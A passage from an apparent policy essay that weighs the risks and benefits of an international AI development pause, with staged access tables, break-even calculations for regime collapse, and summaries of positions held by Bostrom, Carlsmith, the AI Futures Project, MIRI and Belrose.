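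Barnett and Scher imagine that a halt might include an international project to develop AI slowly, with more uses of AI permitted as understanding grows. They would like all countries to take part as more equal partners and share the benefits. They leave most of the details to future research, including what other countries could do if the party controlling the project broke its promises.

A sensible order for opening the project would start with access it can withdraw. The table is one way of arranging this.

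| Stage | Who gets access | What they get | Can the project take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Independent auditors and safety researchers | Models and safety cases, inside secure sites | Access yes, knowledge no |
| 2 | Defenders of software, infrastructure and public health | Models through a monitored service | Yes |
| 3 | Companies and the public in all member countries | Approved models through the same service | Yes, but at a growing economic cost |
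| 4 | Licensed developers | Training methods, and chips in monitored facilities | Chips yes, methods no |
| 5 | Anyone | Weights of older models judged harmless if altered | No |

The first three stages let many people use AI without adding to the number of critical attempts, because only the original project trains frontier models. The fourth stage adds new developers, whose licences could require each of them to meet the same security standard, stay below the common ceiling and submit its own safety cases. Admitting them one at a time would let each learn from the one before. In the earlier example with six developers, taking turns and learning from each other cut the total risk from 26% to 10%.

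Countries outside the project may not accept this order, since it leaves them as customers for years before they can train anything. Starting the second and third stages early, and letting member countries nominate some of the auditors, might persuade them to wait. The project's owners, by contrast, are tempted to stop at the third stage indefinitely, citing safety, and keep the income and the power. A deadline for deciding on the first outside licence would make that harder, provided a body other than the project made the decision.

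### If the regime collapses first

A regime may end before any of this is finished. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues for slowing down now until the world has the security, governance and risk management to slow down again later, when it matters most. The same preparations would be useful after a collapse. Barnett and Scher list an emergency plan for governments and AI projects among the open questions, so what follows is a sketch of its main parts.

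The countries that still want limits should keep them among themselves. As Carlsmith points out about any developer that slows down alone, such a coalition would have only as much time as its lead provided. That time depends on how fast chips grew. Suppose the coalition's largest lab has ten times the compute of the largest lab outside, and both start from the frozen frontier after a three-year pause. If chips grew 1.4-fold a year, the earlier calculation gives the outside lab 2.6 years to make what would normally be 18 months of progress, and the coalition's lab less than one. The coalition could hold its ceiling for about 20 months and still make that progress first. If chips grew fourfold a year, it could wait roughly six months. Cutting off exports and chip rentals to outsiders would lengthen both periods, while theft of the coalition's methods would shorten them.

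The coalition could raise the ceiling faster than planned without allowing an unrestricted race. It could still require a safety case for each step and lower the standard only as far as the outsiders' progress made necessary. If each member set its own pace instead, the members would soon be racing one another as well as the defector.

Safety research should go to everyone, including the defector, because a failure of the defector's AI would harm the coalition too. Carlsmith thinks sharing safety research can reveal secrets, but that this risk is easier to manage than the risk of sharing the material behind a safety case. Researchers could sort their results while the regime still held, because the coalition would not have time to do it during a crisis. Methods for detecting deception, for example, would then be ready to publish on the first day, while results that would mainly help someone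 train a stronger model would stay private.

Each project in the coalition would also have to tighten the security of its model weights within hours, even if that meant withdrawing its strongest models from ordinary customers. Older models could keep running so that hospitals and businesses that relied on AI did not suddenly lose it.

But defenders would need the strongest models before attackers had anything similar. A project could let security teams and public health agencies use them through a monitored service, without handing over the weights. If the coalition set aside 200,000 H100s, about 1% of the total sold by the end of 2025, it could run around 250,000 long tasks at once on the earlier assumptions. These tasks could include looking for weaknesses in power grids, hospitals and widely used software. People would still have to install the repairs, which may take longer than finding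 the flaws.

Much of this defensive work could start before any collapse. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend that the US government speed up the defensive use of AI and technologies that help society withstand disruption. They chose measures that would impose little burden or bring clear benefits even if the feared automation of AI research never happened. Listing the defenders, vetting them and giving them practice with weaker models would also impose little burden, and it would save weeks in a crisis that might last only months.

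## Weighing the objection against the benefits of consolidation

A wind-down plan is useful only if the regime lasts long enough to carry it out. A government can't know this when it decides whether to join, so it has to weigh the protection from a regime that lasts against the extra danger from one that collapses.

### The break-even calculation

Suppose that without a regime, *n* developers each make one critical attempt, and each attempt has an independent chance *p* of an uncorrectable failure. Then

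risk without a regime = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With a regime, let *s* be the chance that it lasts until an orderly exit. Then

risk with a regime = *s* × (risk after an orderly exit) + (1 − *s*) × (risk after a collapse)

Setting the two risks equal and solving for *s* gives

break-even *s* = (risk after a collapse − risk without a regime) / (risk after a collapse − risk after an orderly exit)

With *p* at 10% and five developers, the risk without a regime is 41%. Suppose an orderly exit carries a 10% risk, the same as a single attempt, and a collapse carries 60%. The break-even *s* is then (60 − 41) / (60 − 10), or 38%. Compared with having no regime, an orderly exit lowers the risk by 31 percentage points and a collapse raises it by 19, so a regime can be worth having even if it will probably collapse.

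Of the objection's five premises, only the abrupt ending concerns *s*. The other four affect the risk after a collapse.

If a collapse is no worse than having had no regime, the objection fails for any value of *s*. In the example, a collapse that carried a 41% risk would leave the world facing the same risk as it would have without a regime, so any chance of an orderly exit would be a gain. Critics therefore have to show that a collapse would be more dangerous than the race the regime prevented, in which several developers would also have been rushing.

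### Changing the inputs

Each row of the table changes one input and leaves the others as they were.

| Change to the example | Risk without a regime | Break-even *s* |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 38% |
| Each attempt fails 5% of the time | 23% | 75% |
| Each attempt fails 15% of the time | 56% | 9% |
| Three developers | 27% | 66% |
| Eight developers | 57% | 6% |
| Orderly exit carries 5% | 41% | 35% |
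| Orderly exit carries 20% | 41% | 48% |
| Collapse carries 50% | 41% | 23% |
| Collapse carries 80% | 41% | 56% |

The result depends most on how dangerous the world would be without a regime. Even if a collapse made catastrophe certain, the break-even *s* would rise only to 66%.

The rows for *p* exaggerate its effect, though, because AI that is less dangerous in a race is presumably also less dangerous after an orderly exit or a collapse. If the failure chance per attempt is 5% and the other two risks shrink to match, the risk is 5% after an orderly exit and 36% after a collapse. The break-even *s* is then 43%, close to the original 38%. General optimism or pessimism about AI therefore matters less than it seems to, and less than how much worse a collapse is than an ordinary race.

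The length of the regime affects *s* directly. In the earlier illustration, each US presidential election had a 15% chance of ending the regime, so a 20-year halt had a 44% chance of surviving all five elections. With the example's other inputs, its total risk would be 38%, barely better than 41%. A regime that had to survive only one election would have a total risk of 17.5%. A longer halt also gives safety research more time, which lowers the risk after an orderly exit, but it lets more chips and methods accumulate, which raises the risk after a collapse.

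### Correlated failures

The example treats the attempts as independent, although developers who share methods would tend to fail together.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that all five developers succeed or fail together and a 50% chance that their outcomes are independent. The risk without a regime is then halfway between 10% and 41%, or about 25%. If the collapse risk stayed at 60%, the break-even *s* would rise to 69%. But the developers would also share methods after a collapse, so their outcomes would be correlated then too. Five independent attempts with a 17% chance of failure each would produce a 60% collapse risk, and the same correlation reduces it to 38%. The break-even *s* is then 45%, not much higher than before.

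With perfect correlation, a race carries a 10% risk and a collapse 17%. If an orderly exit also carries 10%, the regime gains nothing by reducing the number of attempts, and a collapse raises the risk. The case for the regime then depends on the time it provides for research. If that time halved the risk after an orderly exit to 5%, the break-even *s* would be about 57%.

A similar problem arises if the first developer to succeed could use its AI to protect everyone from later failures. Preventing the other four attempts would then matter less.

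### Safety knowledge that survives a collapse

A collapsed regime may still have produced useful research. Gan's model does not assume that safety knowledge is lost when a pause ends. A 60% risk corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.92, and a 41% risk to 0.53. If the research done because of the regime cut the hazard by 43%, a collapse would be no worse than having had no regime, and the objection would fail on these numbers.

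Cutting the hazard by only a quarter still lowers the risk after a collapse from 60% to 50%, and after an orderly exit from 10% to about 8%. The break-even *s* falls from 38% to 21%.

At the research productivity in Gan's scenario, a lab that put all its compute into safety research would halve the hazard in 2.9 months, so a 43% cut would take less than two and a half months. This is probably far too optimistic, since the productivity figure is a guess. But even if half of the knowledge failed to carry over to stronger models, the lab would need less than five months for the 43% cut, which is short compared with a regime that lasts years.

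The knowledge also has to reach the developers who restart, and they have to use it. Published methods would survive the end of a treaty, but monitoring bodies and experienced teams might not. Some methods would take up a developer's time or compute during a race. A regime could do more to protect against the effects of its own collapse by funding safety methods that are easy to share and need little time or compute than by funding ones that only its own project could apply.

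### Bostrom on the cost of waiting

The calculation so far treats a catastrophe next year and one 20 years from now as equally bad, and leaves out what people lose while they wait. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) starts from this loss. It considers only the interests of people alive now, nearly all of whom will die within decades unless medicine improves dramatically. Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal.

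In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average. Superintelligence could keep their yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. Building it immediately then raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. If it would leave people with only 60 years instead of 1,400, the limit is 33%.

He then lets the risk fall as safety research advances and asks how long to wait. The best time to launch is after

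wait in years = ln(*p₀* × (*m₀* + *r*) / (*m₀* − *m₁*)) / *r*

Here *p₀* is the risk of catastrophe from launching today and *r* is the rate at which that risk falls. The yearly death rate is *m₀* before superintelligence (2.5%, or one in 40) and *m₁* after it (about 0.07%). A negative result means launching at once. The version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* posted on a forum includes these results:

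| Yearly fall in AI risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | no wait | no wait | no wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | no wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The yearly fall in risk is relative, so a 20% risk that falls by 10% becomes 18%. Unless the starting risk is very high, waits are short when research is very slow, because waiting achieves little, or very fast, because the work is soon done.

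Carlsmith thinks an annual death rate of 2.5% is much too high. Using his 0.75% in Bostrom's formula lengthens the wait in the table from eight months to about 11 years. The lower rate describes the next few years well, so it seems better for judging a pause of that length, and it makes such a pause more attractive than Bostrom's table suggests. It is too low for longer periods because people now alive will die faster as they age. A constant 0.75% would give them another 133 years on average.

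Bostrom also models safety research that speeds up once researchers have the dangerous system to study. The risk then falls at 70% a year for the first few months, 25% a year for the next year, and more slowly after that. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach that system quickly and then pause for a few months or a few years. Most of a long halt before then would pass while safety research is slow.

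He lists overhang among the ways a pause could backfire. If hardware and algorithms keep improving, he warns, AI could advance explosively when the pause ends, in a world that has had no practice with weaker systems. In a more extreme case, the pause lasts until dangerous models can run on consumer hardware, and nobody can control them. Supporters of a pause can answer that a successful one would also stop progress in hardware and algorithms. That applies to a well-designed regime, but the calculation must also include the chance of a worse one.

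He also lists the opposite danger, a pause that never ends. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use its lead to take extra precautions, because that pause ends when a competitor catches up. It should also create little overhang, since competitors keep advancing and the leader stops only briefly. He considers a short agreement between the United States and China possible if they are equally advanced, but worries that a strict global ban could become permanent.

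The break-even calculation can also include the harm from delay. Suppose the regime delays superintelligence by five years whether or not it collapses, and that dying during those years is as bad as dying in a catastrophe. The break-even *s* then rises from 38% to 54% at Bostrom's death rate, or to 43% at Carlsmith's. If only the survival of humanity counts, the relevant harm is the yearly risk of some other existential catastrophe. Carlsmith's figure of 0.1% for that risk raises the break-even *s* only to 39%.

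The last figure would be higher if other dangers grew during the wait. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, states that delay tends to reduce total existential risk if the risk from AI is large relative to the other risks combined. He lists a hardware overhang among the things that could make AI riskier.

The choice between the higher and lower figures is largely ethical. Carlsmith calls it a "morally glaring omission" to ignore future people when the whole future of humanity is at risk. Bostrom leaves their interests for later work. He appears to have written in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he would not claim that counting only existing people is the correct view. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom still reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

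### What the other positions dispute

Most other participants in the debate disagree about how dangerous an ordinary race is and how much restraint would help. The next table applies the break-even formula to several pairs of figures under the harshest assumption, that collapse makes catastrophe certain.

| Source of the figures | Risk without a regime | Risk after an orderly exit | Break-even *s* |
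|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 41% | 10% | 66% |
| Carlsmith's two-country example | 55% | 10% | 50% |
| AI Futures Project's judgements, as Gan uses them | 75% | 40% | 42% |
| Near-certain catastrophe, roughly halved by restraint | 95% | 50% | 10% |
| Belrose, counting tyranny as a catastrophe | 1–2% | at least 30% | none |

The 55% is the midpoint of the two risks in Carlsmith's example, which he gives as an illustration, not a forecast. The row for near-certain catastrophe is also illustrative.

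Carlsmith thinks a few years of restraint are attainable and worth having. He expects *s* in the formula to be reasonably high for a short regime and to fall as secret research accumulates. He also expects the risk after an orderly exit to fall fastest at the start, because researchers can make the easiest safety improvements first. Together, these expectations favour a regime that lasts years rather than decades. He wants governments to build the ability to restrain AI even before they are sure they need it. But he warns that a particular regime could do more harm than good even while the risk from misaligned AI remained significant.

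The AI Futures Project disagrees with him mainly about how fast safety research reduces the risk. Lifland writes that the group does not think researchers are just a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, and that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so he concludes that the two countries probably have to cooperate. If this is right, a short regime mostly faces the risks of collapse before it has gained much safety. To limit the damage if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, the group's fallback is for the United States to resume development only as fast as it must to stay ahead, while trying to slow China down.

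People at MIRI generally put the risk without a regime even higher. Bostrom describes Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of its leading figures, as treating the arrival of superintelligence as almost certain doom. If they are right, a collapse can hardly make matters worse, and the overhang objection has little force even if all five of its premises are true. Whether restraint can reduce the risk at all matters much more. Yudkowsky and Soares think that would take a very long halt, during which genetic engineering might produce people intelligent enough to solve the problem. Barnett adds that governments that wait may lose the ability to restrain AI later, so declining to build a regime now is also risky.

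Belrose disputes different inputs. In the 2023 debate, she put the existential risk from technical alignment failure at 1% to 2%, and the chance of tyranny if a global pause succeeded at roughly 30% to 40%. On those figures, even a regime that lasts does more harm than good, so no value of *s* can justify it. She also thought that governments would probably fail to establish a global pause and that a partial one would mostly backfire, implying a low *s* and a bad outcome when the regime fails. Overhang adds to her case, but she would oppose a pause even without it.

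One of her opponents replied that nuclear treaties had contained those weapons fairly well without creating a world dictatorship. This gives some reason to doubt the 30%, although a regime policing AI research might need far more intrusive powers. Concentration of power is a separate risk from overhang, and it counts against even a regime that never collapses. If an orderly exit in the original example also had an independent 30% chance of tyranny, its total risk would be 37%, and the break-even *s* would rise from 38% to 83%.
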